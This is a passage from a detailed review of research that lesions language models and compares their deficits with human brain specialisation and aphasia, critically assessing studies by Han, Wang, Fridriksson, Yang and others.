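- **Formal reasoning** (20 tasks), which covers arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short computer programs.
- **Physical reasoning** (9 tasks), such as whether a rubber duck floats.
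- **Social reasoning** (9 tasks), such as how someone feels after winning a competition.

Every question had a contrasting version with a different right answer; in the competition example, the person loses instead of winning. The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights and used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons that mattered most for each task.

They measured overlap in the same way as Hanna and colleagues. It averaged 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. In a model with two million neurons, each task has a list of 2,000, so two lists share about 460 neurons if the tasks are from the same domain and about 120 if they are not. Two random lists would share about two, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

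Han and colleagues then ablated the neurons for one task and tested the model on another, replacing each activation with its value for the contrasting version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points if the tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points if they didn't. The domains differed considerably:

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within the domain | Loss in other domains | Loss from ablating other domains' neurons |
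|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points | 3.7 points |

The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplied about two-thirds of the pairs of tasks from the same domain. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. For social reasoning, the loss within the domain did not differ statistically significantly from the loss outside it in either direction.

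The best evidence for a double dissociation comes from language and formal reasoning. Ablating language neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by about 20 points and hardly affected anything else. Ablating formal-reasoning neurons had a large effect on formal reasoning, while accuracy on language tasks barely fell when the ablated neurons came from any domain other than language. The pair passes Shallice's stricter test, so a single shared resource can't explain the results. The pattern across tasks was similar in all six models, which came from four developers.

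For each of the four domains, most of the important neurons were in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons were also common in early ones. Neurons in the same layer therefore specialise in different domains, so a lesion that destroyed a whole layer would probably harm several domains at once.

### Could the wording explain it?

Tasks from the same domain tend to use similar words. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings, so the shared neurons might respond to vocabulary rather than do any reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by sorting the tasks into four groups, first by the neurons they shared and then by the similarity of their questions. They compared each grouping with the four domains on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. Of four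 measures of question similarity, comparing the meanings of whole sentences scored highest, at 0.39, and a simple comparison of vocabulary scored 0.12. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers controlled for any of these measures, although controlling for sentence meaning reduced the effect most.

The researchers also repeated the analysis on the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million weights. Each question had two versions, and the model got both right for 77% of the language questions, but only 3% of the formal ones, 5% of the physical ones and 9% of the social ones. Guessing would give 25%, but the model scored lower on these three types because it usually gave the same answer to both versions. The language tasks still shared neurons, but once the researchers left them out, little grouping remained among the reasoning tasks.

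Han and colleagues conclude that the divisions appear only in a model that can do the tasks, and aren't an artefact of the questions. The comparison rules out the simplest artefact, in which similar questions would produce similar lists of neurons in any model. But attribution patching identifies the neurons that make a model change its answer, and GPT-2 rarely changed its answer on the reasoning tasks. Its lists for those tasks may be mostly noise. If so, they would probably show no grouping, whatever causes the grouping in larger models.

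Neither control accounts for the type of answer. More than half of the formal tasks end in a number, and the researchers measured each neuron just before the model gave its answer. Some of the shared neurons may therefore help to produce numbers without doing any calculation. Arithmetic questions with yes-or-no answers would help to test this.

The contrasting questions also give "language" a narrow meaning. A model has to read English whether the answer is "The keys are" or "The key is", and neurons that do the same work for both versions score near zero and never appear on the list. The remaining neurons carry distinctions such as singular and plural. This probably helps to explain why Han's language lesions spared reasoning, while the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues removed left models unable to read a question. A model with Han's lesion has lost some of its grammar but can still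 understand what it reads.

On the match with the brain, Han and colleagues note that many of their 46 tasks have never been given to people in a scanner. They assigned those tasks to domains according to what each brain network is generally thought to do.

### Why the two studies differ

Hanna and colleagues found little overlap between language tasks and no common language circuit, while Han and colleagues reported a distinct language system. Yet overlap between language tasks was higher in Hanna's study (a median of 0.15) than in Han's (an average of 9.9%, or about 0.10). The studies differ more in how much language tasks share with other tasks, which was 0.11 for Hanna and 0.01 for Han.

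The thresholds probably account for much of this. Han and colleagues kept only the top 0.1% of neurons. Hanna and colleagues kept enough connections to recover 85% of the model's performance, which brings in general-purpose machinery such as the feed-forward backbone. When Han and colleagues widened their own lists, the division between domains faded:

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains |
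|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% |

The figures in the last row are close to Hanna's 0.15 and 0.11. This may be partly a coincidence, since one study counted neurons and the other connections, and large lists overlap more by chance. But it is consistent with a simple explanation, that each kind of task has a few specialised neurons and also relies on a much larger set that many tasks use.

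The amount of overlap may also depend on which parts the researchers counted. Two tasks can share a component without sharing a connection if the component's output goes to different places for each task. Hanna and colleagues still found low overlap when they repeated their analysis with neurons. However, their "neurons" were positions in the vectors that components produce, while Han's were the numbers inside the feed-forward components. Hanna and colleagues' neuron circuits were also far larger than Han's lists.

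The choice of tasks also matters. Three of Han's eight language tasks test whether words like "this" and "these" agree with a noun, so we would expect those three to share neurons. Hanna's formal tasks were more varied. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports this explanation. It applied a localiser to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found that several kinds of agreement share units. Agreement may have its own specialised parts even if "language" as a whole does not.

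Finally, Han's smallest model was three times the size of Hanna's largest and had been trained to follow instructions. Larger models might be more sharply divided into specialised parts, but comparing the two studies cannot show this because they differ in so many other ways. Among Han's six models, the one with 123 billion weights was no more divided than the others.

The way researchers rank neurons can change which ability looks specialised. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports an experiment on Chinese and English in 17 models. Ablating the neurons ranked most important for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but ablating those ranked most important for English did not reliably hurt English more. A different ranking method reversed this asymmetry. Taken together, the two lesions separated the languages in all 17 models, so the overall division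 was more dependable than the result for either language alone.

### Is a swapped activation a lesion?

It would be odd to call the swapped activations in Han's main experiment damage in the clinical sense. A stroke may silence tissue or make it fire abnormally, but it doesn't replace a patient's brain activity for each question with the activity for a different question that has a different answer. The swap is also temporary.

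Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, using averages and zeros. These changes can be lasting, so they are closer to lesions. Each cell below shows the loss in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then in other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Contrasting values | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6, 0.4 | 6.2, 0.6 | 8.5, 0.7 |
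| Formal reasoning | 32.9, 2.7 | 8.0, 0.6 | 6.2, 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9, 3.6 | 1.8, 0.6 | 3.7, 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6, 1.5 | 1.9, 0.6 | 1.5, 0.6 |

With either kind of lasting lesion, every domain still lost more from damage to its own neurons. Language and formal reasoning still show a double dissociation, which is good evidence for claim (a), that damage to a model can impair one ability and spare another. But the deficits are small. A loss of 6 or 8 points is far milder than the deficit of K.F., who could reliably repeat only one digit, and a loss of 1.5 points on social tasks would be hard to notice. Most of the large effects in the main experiment came from giving the model misleading information.

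The lesions were tiny, and later layers may have compensated for them. Larger lesions might produce deficits more like those of patients. For example, Han and colleagues set the top 5% of a domain's neurons to zero and asked the model how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right when it lost its language neurons. Without its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote good English but wrongly said that the heated band would return more closely to its original length. This evidence comes from a single question, though, and a lesion of that size may also be less selective, as it was when Han and colleagues swapped activations.

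### Social reasoning

Social reasoning had the weakest results in Han's experiments, and localisers also worked poorly for it. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead looked for individual weights involved in social reasoning. In one of their questions, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. A model with some theory of mind should predict that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate.

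For each weight, they calculated how sensitive the model's answers were to a small change:

sensitivity = average of *g*² over the questions

Here *g* is the gradient of the model's error with respect to that weight. They chose the most sensitive weights, left out any that also mattered for predicting ordinary text, and replaced each remaining one with the average of the other weights in the same matrix. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's weights in this way substantially reduced its performance on false-belief questions but hardly raised its perplexity on ordinary text. Changing random weights had no effect.

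Petrova (2025), in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, reported on a study published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. The lesion that impaired social reasoning also made models worse at copying a sequence of tokens, and most of them did worse on a broad test of knowledge and understanding. These wider deficits count against the theory-of-mind module that the headline might suggest.

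Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way these models represent word order. Many transformers use rotary position encoding, which rotates parts of each token's vector by an angle that depends on the token's position. This lets attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. The sensitive weights affected the parts of the vectors that carry most of this information. Attention that isn't needed elsewhere tends to go to the first token, but after the lesion it moved to other tokens. They found no such set of weights in a model from the Jamba family, which doesn't use rotary encoding.

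Stories about false beliefs require a reader to track who saw what and where each object is, so damage to a model's handling of word order could easily disrupt its understanding of them. Calling the damaged weights "theory-of-mind weights" would repeat the mistake of naming a "Donkey Kong transistor". Wu and colleagues also tried lesions of several sizes on each model and reported the one that harmed theory of mind most, which will have made the effect look larger. The damaged models passed a basic check by predicting ordinary text about as well as before, but their deficit still wasn't selective.

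Localisers for theory of mind may work better with more items. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, wrote new localisers with 1,400 items in place of the earlier twenty stories. They asked whether models use the same parts for theory of mind and for pragmatics (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony). People seem to use some brain areas for both. The researchers zeroed up to 1% of the units in each of 20 models, and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of units that showed the least preference for theory-of-mind items.

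Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on both kinds of task, by slightly more than the control lesion did. It caused no clear loss on two tests of general language ability. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as "suggestive evidence" that the two social abilities share machinery. But the loss in pragmatics was not reliably larger than the loss in general language, so the deficit may not be specifically social. Only three of their eight methods of choosing units produced lesions that were clearly more harmful than the control lesions. Those three did not include the localiser about speakers' intentions, which might be expected to be the most relevant to pragmatics.

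They also found that the lesions impaired entity tracking (following which object is where) about as much as they impaired the social tasks. This agrees with Wu's results, and both studies suggest that the lesions damage a more basic ability that social tasks need, perhaps keeping track of people and objects through a story. Social reasoning is therefore poor evidence for claim (b), that the abilities a model can lose separately match human faculties.

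### Would interference produce specialised parts?

Brains may divide their work partly to save energy. Active neurons use a lot of energy, and if each task uses its own small set of neurons, most others can stay inactive. Han and colleagues point out that this can't explain specialisation in a transformer, because nothing in its training penalises it for using many neurons at once.

They propose that interference is the cause. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to work out a suspect's motives and the path of a bullet at the same time. If the same neurons represented both, the two kinds of information could become confused. Interference could also occur during learning, when improving one ability harms another. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that small networks can abruptly forget one task when they learn the next.

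Some simple mathematics shows how separate parts would help. For each weight, let *g* be the gradient of the model's error on arithmetic and *h* the gradient of its error on social reasoning. Training on arithmetic changes the weight by −*ηg*, where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The error on social reasoning then changes by approximately:

−*η* Σ *gh*

The sum covers all the weights. If it is negative, the arithmetic lesson makes social reasoning worse. If the two abilities depend on different weights, at least one of *g* and *h* is zero for each weight, so the sum is zero and learning one ability does not disturb the other. If the sum is positive, learning one ability improves the other, which is a reason for them to share weights. Addition in digits and addition in words may be an example. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic tasks in different formats used many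 of the same neurons.

Han and colleagues offer this explanation in their discussion but did not test it. All six of their models had finished training, so the experiments can't show what caused the specialisation. They cite earlier work in which networks trained to recognise both faces and objects developed separate parts for each. That work shows specialisation can arise without anyone designing it, but it doesn't identify interference as the cause.

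Grammar and arithmetic might also come to rely on different neurons without ever interfering with each other, because a neuron that detects plural nouns is no use for subtraction. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by measuring Σ *gh* for pairs of tasks throughout training. If interference is the cause, the pairs that conflict most early on should end up sharing the fewest neurons, and preventing the conflict should leave the model less divided.

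## Can a damaged model be made to err like patients with aphasia?

When Han and colleagues lesioned a model, it lost some of its grammar but almost none of its arithmetic. They did not examine whether the damaged model sounded like a patient. Other researchers have damaged models, given them a test that clinicians use for aphasia, and compared their mistakes with those of people who have had strokes. A convincing match would support claim (b), that the abilities a model can lose separately match human faculties. It might also support claim (c), that a model's deficits combine into the syndromes seen in patients.

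### Describing a picture

Clinicians often ask people with aphasia to describe a drawing called the "Cookie Theft" picture. Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, gave it to a Chinese model that can process images as well as text, and compared the model's descriptions with those of 51 Mandarin speakers with aphasia. Sixteen had Broca's aphasia, 11 had Wernicke's, and 24 had global aphasia, which severely impairs words, meaning and grammar.

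Wang and Li made lesions of three sizes, disabling whole layers, then single attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention component, 32 in each layer of this model), then small sets of weights. To choose the weights, they trained the model on healthy people's descriptions and found the weights with the largest gradient changes. They disabled the top 1% in each of the 224 weight matrices in the model's layers.

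The study used two measures of similarity to decide which patients a damaged model resembled. BLEU-1 is roughly the share of words in one text that also appear in another, and BERTScore uses a second language model to compare the words' meanings. Lesions of whole layers or single heads made the output most similar to the speech of patients with Wernicke's aphasia. But the damaged models weren't much like any of the patients. On a scale that runs to 1, the average BLEU-1 scores for layer lesions were 0.09 for Wernicke's, 0.08 for global and 0.06 for Broca's aphasia.

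Damaging weights in 16 matrices produced output most like Broca's aphasia, compared with five matrices for Wernicke's and three for global aphasia. Because Broca's aphasia required damage to more matrices, Wang and Li concluded that deficits of meaning are easy to produce in a model and deficits of grammar are hard. *Emergent modularity in large language models*, a longer preprint of this work, adds conduction aphasia to the easy group and anomic aphasia, in which people mainly have trouble finding words, to the hard group.

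The count of matrices could equally support the opposite conclusion, that Broca's aphasia is the easier of the two to produce. If the researchers damaged one matrix at a time, as their description suggests, then 16 lesions each produced something like Broca's aphasia and only five produced something like Wernicke's. The results for layers and heads support their conclusion better.

A more serious problem is that some of the output was not like human speech at all. The lesions that supposedly caused global aphasia made the model print strings such as "t-000}". Wang and Li suggest that the lesioned weights help to encode Chinese characters. Some group of patients will always score as the closest match, even for gibberish, unless one of the options is "none of these".

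*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) added that option. The researchers trained a classifier on 2,584 transcripts from patients and healthy speakers and 259 "model scrambles", failures typical of machines such as stray brackets or endless repetition. They then applied the weight-lesion method from Wang and Li's project to seven models, which had to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The target was Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia of any kind, which made 42 combinations of model, task and target. The method succeeded in two combinations, both with aphasia of any kind as the target.

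The researchers' own method succeeded in 38 of the 42. It switches off attention heads, starting with those whose removal most raises the classifier's score for the target, until that score passes 50%. This comparison favours the new method, because the classifier both guides the search and judges the result. Still, human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers, so a biased classifier probably doesn't explain why the older method did so badly.

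### A dense model and a mixture of experts

Wang and colleagues, a separate team that also includes Jixing Li, used patients' speech to choose what to damage. They used OLMo, a "dense" model, which uses all its weights for every token, and OLMoE, the matching mixture of experts. They fine-tuned each model on 313 samples of speech from people with Broca's aphasia and, separately, on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's, all from AphasiaBank, a large archive of patients' speech. To check the results, they trained a classifier on a different collection of patients' speech, and it assigned 80% to 95% of the fine-tuned models' outputs to the intended type of aphasia.

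During the fine-tuning, they gave every unit a score:

score = Σ |*g* × *w*|

Here *w* is a weight, *g* is its gradient, and the sum covers all the unit's weights and all training steps. A unit was a whole expert in OLMoE and a feed-forward neuron in OLMo. The researchers then disabled between 0.5% and 2% of the units in the original models, starting with the highest scores. OLMoE has 16 layers with 64 experts each, so 2% is about 20 experts.

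They tested the damaged models on the parts of the Western Aphasia Battery that work as text. The battery combines four subtests into an "aphasia quotient" out of 100:

AQ = 2 × (speech + comprehension + repetition + naming)

Speech counts for up to 20 points and each of the others for up to 10. A person who scores below 93.8 is classed as having aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so losing about one point would put any of them below that cutoff.

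Larger lesions lowered the score more. Random lesions of the same size lowered it less than targeted ones, especially when the researchers disabled 2% of the units. In the dense model, the Broca and Wernicke lesions eventually lowered the score to a similar level. In the mixture of experts, the Wernicke lesions lowered it faster than the Broca lesions, and the gap was widest at around 2%. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that a mixture of experts keeps the functions behind the two syndromes more separate than a dense model does. Their group's earlier paper, *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025), had similarly linked Wernicke-like deficits to localised damage and Broca-like deficits to damage spread over many experts. It also reported attempts to retrain the damaged model.

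But a single severity score can't show a dissociation. Consider two invented patients:

| Subtest | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech (of 20) | 8 | 15 |
| Comprehension (of 10) | 9 | 4 |
| Repetition (of 10) | 6 | 5 |
| Naming (of 10) | 7 | 6 |
| Aphasia quotient (of 100) | 60 | 60 |

Patient 1 speaks badly and understands well, and patient 2 does the reverse, yet they have the same quotient. So the two lesions in OLMo might have caused quite different deficits even though their scores converged. The gap between the two lesions' scores in OLMoE shows that one lesion did more harm, but not that it harmed a different ability. Shallice's test for a double dissociation requires at least two scores for each lesion, which the four subtest scores would have provided.

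Targeted lesions might also do more harm than random ones simply because they disable experts that the model uses more often. OLMoE's router sends each token to eight of the 64 experts in a layer. An expert that the router uses often gets more gradient during fine-tuning, so it will tend to score highly, and disabling it will disrupt more of the model's processing whatever its function. A better control would be to disable random experts that the router uses as often as the targeted ones.

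The best evidence for a difference between the two models comes from another part of the study, in which Wang and colleagues ablated units one at a time and measured how much each mattered for various kinds of grammar. The units linked to Broca's aphasia and those linked to Wernicke's had nearly the same profile in OLMo, but more distinct profiles in OLMoE. There, the experts linked to Broca's aphasia mattered relatively more for argument structure, the rules about which nouns a verb requires. However, an expert is far larger than a neuron, and the study included only one model of each kind.

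The damaged models' answers to "How are you today?" hint at different types of aphasia. The intact model answered, "I am fine, thank you." After the Broca lesion, OLMoE answered only "Yes", and after the Wernicke lesion, OLMo answered, "You are not an AI model." The Broca answer is short and the Wernicke answer is fluent but irrelevant, as expected. However, these are answers to a single question.

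*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* supports the finding that the two lesions overlap in dense models. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions typically shared 54% of the attention heads in the smaller lesion, about three times as many as expected by chance. When removing a head made an answer more like Broca's aphasia, the answer usually became more like Wernicke's as well. The researchers did not test a mixture of experts, so the evidence for that half of the contrast still comes from OLMoE.

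### From a model's errors to a patient's brain

A stroke patient's mistakes are a clue to where the brain is damaged. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, tried to use this relationship to interpret damage to a model. They used LLaVA, which can name pictures and whose language component has 13 billion weights in 40 layers. They created 7,200 damaged models by multiplying the weights of randomly chosen units in a single layer by random noise, varying the layer, the share of units and the amount of noise.

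Each damaged model took a picture-naming test and answered ten questions that called for a missing word or a short answer. The researchers sorted the responses into correct answers and several types of error, such as words related in meaning to the correct answer, words or non-words that sounded like it, and failures to respond. The proportions of each type make up the model's error profile. The researchers also had error profiles for 214 stroke patients on the naming test and 184 on the questions, along with brain scans.

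The analysis had four steps:

1. Using the patients' data, fit equations that predict the damage to each of 24 brain regions from an error profile.
2. Enter a damaged model's error profile, *e*, to get a predicted brain lesion, *f*(*e*).
3. Find the five patients whose error profiles are closest to *e*, and average their actual lesions to get *M*(*e*).
4. Check whether *f*(*e*) correlates more strongly with *M*(*e*) than with the average lesion of five random patients.

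The researchers left out models that made hardly any errors or whose errors were nearly all of one type. Among the remaining damaged models, the similar patients gave the stronger correlation for 67.1% on picture naming and 68.3% on the questions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The average gain in correlation was only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for the questions. The median gain for naming was larger, at 0.073, so the correlation must have fallen sharply for some models.

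These results provide very little evidence about the model's layers. The predicted lesion and the choice of the five patients depend only on *e*, and the comparison doesn't take into account which layer the researchers damaged. If the equations work reasonably well for people, *f*(*e*) will resemble the average lesion of patients with profiles like *e*, which is what *M*(*e*) estimates. The two should therefore agree better than chance wherever *e* came from, and a plausible error profile that someone made up should give a similar result.

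The random control doesn't address this, because it replaces the patients and keeps the model's profile. A more useful control would replace the model's profiles with made-up ones that have similar proportions of errors. If those did just as well, the 67% and 68% would reflect the stroke patients' error profiles rather than anything specific to the model. The study does show that a damaged model can produce error profiles within the human range, which is a weaker but nontrivial result.

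Fridriksson and colleagues also found that profiles with many meaning errors predicted damage lower in the temporal lobe, while profiles with many sound errors predicted damage along an upper pathway that links hearing to speech. Patients usually show the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that it may be "inherited from the training data", which seems almost certain, since the equations were fitted to data from patients. They don't claim that the model and the brain work in the same way. Two of them part-own companies that hold patents on the method.

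They propose a better test that starts with patients and looks for the lesions that make a model err as those patients do. If patients who have trouble with meaning always matched damage to one group of layers, and patients who have trouble with speech sounds always matched damage to another, the layers would appear to be specialized somewhat as the brain is.

### Two hundred thousand damaged models

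Several of the same researchers, mostly at the University of South Carolina, then tried to find a lesion of LLaVA to match each of 278 stroke patients (Yang, Guan et al., 2026, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*). The patients had all taken the Philadelphia Naming Test, which has 175 pictures. The intact model named 158 of them correctly, so the researchers tested the damaged models on those 158 and scaled up the results.

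| Response | Example from a damaged model | Patients' average, of 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | | 82.7 |
| Related in meaning | "corn" for peas | 7.3 |
| Real word with a similar sound ("formal") | "pair" for pear | 20.3 |
| Related in both ways ("mixed") | "pencil" for pen | 1.6 |
| Unrelated word | "ideas" for tractor | 10.7 |
| Invented word | "sassd" for tractor | 14.0 |
| No response | | 38.4 |

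They added noise to one of the 40 layers at a time, using ten noise levels and ten proportions of affected units. They repeated each of these 4,000 settings with 50 random seeds, which gave 200,000 damaged models. For each patient, they looked for the damaged model with the most similar counts. They considered a count close enough if it differed from the patient's by no more than people's counts vary when they take the test twice.

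For 97.8% of patients, at least one damaged model matched six or more of the seven counts, and for 79.5% one matched all seven. These figures sound remarkable, but they come from choosing the best of 200,000 attempts for each patient. Suppose that only one random lesion in a thousand would match a certain patient. The chance of finding at least one match in *n* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

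The chance of finding at least one match is 0.5% with five attempts and 98% with 4,000. This calculation is rough because the damaged models aren't fully independent of one another, but it shows how a long search can find a match for almost any patient.

Yang and colleagues report figures that give a better idea of how good the match is. When they kept each patient's best setting but used the median result across the 50 seeds, the share of patients with at least six matching counts fell from 97.8% to 55.8%. Choosing each patient's setting from 4,000 options raises even this lower figure. A single setting picked at random matched 13.4% of patients this well.

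They also compared real damaged models with artificial error profiles, allowing only five attempts per patient. The real models matched 34.9% of patients on at least six counts, and the artificial profiles matched 25.8%. When five counts were enough, the artificial profiles did just as well as the real models. So the damaged models combine errors in a more human way than the artificial profiles do, but the advantage is modest. Nobody has reported how many patients 200,000 artificial profiles would match, and that comparison is needed to interpret the headline figure.

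The matching was also lenient. A model matched a patient on invented words if their totals differed by no more than about 23 responses. The average patient produced 14, so a model that never invented a word could still match the average patient on this measure.

A patient's errors don't reveal which layer of the model to damage, because lesions in different layers can match the same patient. Yang and colleagues chose six patients and selected two lesion settings for each, one by its best seed and one by its median across seeds. For the first patient, one setting was mild noise in a tenth of the units in layer 10, and the other was stronger noise in 30% of the units in layer 34. Both reproduced at least six of the patient's seven counts. The two settings were in different layers for all six patients, though for some the layers were neighbours.

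The choice of units to damage within a layer also made little difference. Restricting the noise to the units that responded most to the naming task matched 58.3% of patients, compared with 59.4% for random units. This result provides no evidence of units specialized for naming, although the method may have failed to find them.

The studies even reached different conclusions about what each layer does, although they used the same model. Fridriksson and colleagues found that meaning errors were most common after damage to layers 8 to 20, and that the first few layers were relatively robust. Yang and colleagues found meaning errors mainly after damage to layers 17 to 29, and the early layers were the most fragile. The model named an average of 20% of pictures correctly after damage to the first layer and 72% after damage to the last. An earlier poster from the naming project, *Replicating Aphasic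 Picture Naming in Large Language Models* (Desai, Yang and colleagues, 2025), traced invented words mainly to layers 9 to 21, but the 2026 paper traced them mostly to layers above 28. Differences in noise levels and scoring may explain some of these discrepancies. Until someone explains them, these results can't show that particular layers handle meaning or word forms.

### Dell's two weights

Psychologists were fitting models to patients' naming errors long before large language models existed. Gary Dell's model is tiny by comparison. It has one set of units for features of meaning, one for words and one for speech sounds, and the connections between them run in both directions.

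To name a picture of a cat, the model first activates the features of a cat. The activation spreads, with some random noise, and after a fixed time the model selects the most active word. This is usually "cat", but the model may instead select "dog", which shares features of meaning with "cat", "mat", which shares sounds, or "rat", which shares both. The model then activates the chosen word, lets the activation spread again, and selects the most active sounds. An error at this second step usually produces a non-word such as "cag".

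Brain damage weakens the connections. The weight *s* sets the strength of those between meanings and words, and *p* sets the strength of those between words and sounds. Dell, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Voxel-based lesion-parameter mapping*, give an example of a patient who could name only a fifth of the pictures in the Philadelphia Naming Test. They adjusted the two weights until the model's errors were as close as possible to the patient's:

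| Response | Patient | Model with *s* = 0.005 and *p* = 0.018 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 21% |
| Related in meaning | 7% | 12% |
| Real word with a similar sound | 15% | 19% |
| Related in both ways | 2% | 3% |
| Unrelated word | 29% | 20% |
| Non-word | 26% | 26% |

Across 94 patients, the model explained 94.5% of the variation in naming errors, but it could not fit a few patients well with any values of *s* and *p*.

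More impressively, Dell and colleagues used the fitted model to predict how well the same patient would repeat real words. They first asked the patient to repeat invented words, and 78% of the responses were correct. They used this score to set a third weight, for a direct route from hearing to speech sounds. With all three weights fixed, the model predicted that the patient would repeat 98% of real words correctly, despite being able to name so few pictures. The actual figure was 97%.

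Dell's weights also have a meaning. A low *s* with a normal *p* implies that the patient has trouble getting from meanings to words. Researchers can test this against evidence not used in the fitting, as Dell and colleagues did with the brain scans of 103 patients. Damage associated with a low *s* was mostly in different places from damage associated with a low *p*. By contrast, "layer 34, 30% of units, noise of 1.6" doesn't describe any particular problem, especially if a lesion in layer 10 fits nearly as well.

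We could use a language model to test whether a division between words and sounds arises through learning. Dell's model can't show this because Dell and colleagues built in separate units for each, which LLaVA's designers did not do. If a lesion chosen to match a patient's naming errors also predicted how well that patient repeats words or understands sentences, it would be strong evidence that LLaVA had learned a similar division. Yang and colleagues tested only naming, and they caution that similar errors don't imply similar causes.

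### Trying the lesion on a new task

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tested its lesions on new tasks. Each lesion had made a model sound aphasic on one task, either the Cinderella story or the sandwich instructions. The researchers then gave the damaged model the other task and five more prompts, such as a request to describe a happy childhood memory. Lesions chosen to produce Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only one of 184 answers.

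The damaged models were still impaired. On 15 short questions that tested comprehension and repetition, they typically got four right, compared with 8.5 before the damage. The lesions had harmed language in general, but the particular type of aphasia had appeared only in the answer that the search was trying to change, whereas a person with Broca's aphasia still has it when the topic changes.

The researchers made intact models sound like patients much more consistently than lesioned ones. They had a model read transcripts from patients and from healthy people, and calculated the average difference between the two in its residual stream. They then steered the model by adding this difference to the stream as it wrote. In the models that experts checked, steering produced the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, according to the classifier, compared with one of 139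 for lesions of the same models. So a model can imitate patients' speech without being damaged, and sounding like a patient isn't good evidence that it has lost the same abilities as the patient.

This also casts doubt on how Wang and colleagues chose their units. Fine-tuning on patients' speech identifies the parts of a model that help it learn to imitate halting or empty speech, which may not be the parts whose loss would cause it.

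Wang and Li, Wang and colleagues, Fridriksson and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues show that damaged models often get worse gradually, and that the mixture of errors depends on where the damage is and how severe it is. This modestly supports claim (a), that damage can impair one ability and spare another. None of the four studies establishes a double dissociation between two abilities or shows that a lesion chosen for one symptom also produces the rest of a syndrome. All four began with patients' speech or errors and looked for a resemblance. Roll and colleagues instead damaged models and recorded whichever symptoms appeared, and they found patterns largely unlike those of patients.

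### Why speech-sound errors are a poor test

The clearest mismatch in the naming studies involves formal errors, in which a patient says a real word that sounds like the right one. Patients in Yang's study made an average of about 20 formal errors in naming 175 pictures, and those who made mainly formal errors averaged 67. In the damaged models, formal errors made up at most 8.4% of responses, or about 15 in 175, even when the most susceptible layer was damaged. The researchers could not match six patients on six counts, and four of those patients made mainly formal errors, averaging 113 each. In the earlier poster, Desai and colleagues matched formal errors for about 70% of patients, compared with over 95% for every other type of response.

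LLaVA has no sound units like those in Dell's model, where "mat" can replace "cat" because the two words share some of them. In LLaVA, a common word like "cat" is often a single token whose vector reflects how people use the word, so "cat" is likely to be closer to "dog" than to "cot". The model may learn from text that two words rhyme, but nothing in the tokens themselves shows that "cat" and "cot" begin and end with the same sounds. A slightly wrong vector is therefore more likely to lead to a word with a related meaning than to one that sounds similar. This means that a low rate of sound errors would not be evidence of a speech-sound system that is unusually resistant to damage.

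Errors that look sound-based are also hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues rescored 37 million of the damaged models' responses with explicit rules for similarity of sound. Only 1.3% were genuine formal errors, while 7.6% were invented words that shared some sound with the target. But the rules required only a single shared sound in the right place, and only about a third of those invented words kept at least half of the target's sounds. Many of the others were shortened or garbled versions of words related in meaning. When a damaged model writes "pencil" for a pen, the resemblance may come from shared spelling or meaning rather than sound.

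K.F. remembered printed letters much better than spoken ones, and a model that receives only text can't show that difference. Yang and colleagues suggest trying models that process units smaller than words. A model trained on speech would allow a more direct test, because it could mishear or mispronounce words. Researchers could then check whether a lesion impairs its processing of sounds but not of meaning.

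## Do a damaged model's symptoms occur together as patients' symptoms do?

Claim (c) is about combinations of symptoms. A damaged model could produce every symptom of aphasia and still have none of its syndromes, if the symptoms combined differently than they do in patients. To test the claim, researchers need to score patients and models on the same list of symptoms. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) drew up such a list in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, and four of them then used it to score more than 100,000 texts from damaged models.

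### The Text Aphasia Battery

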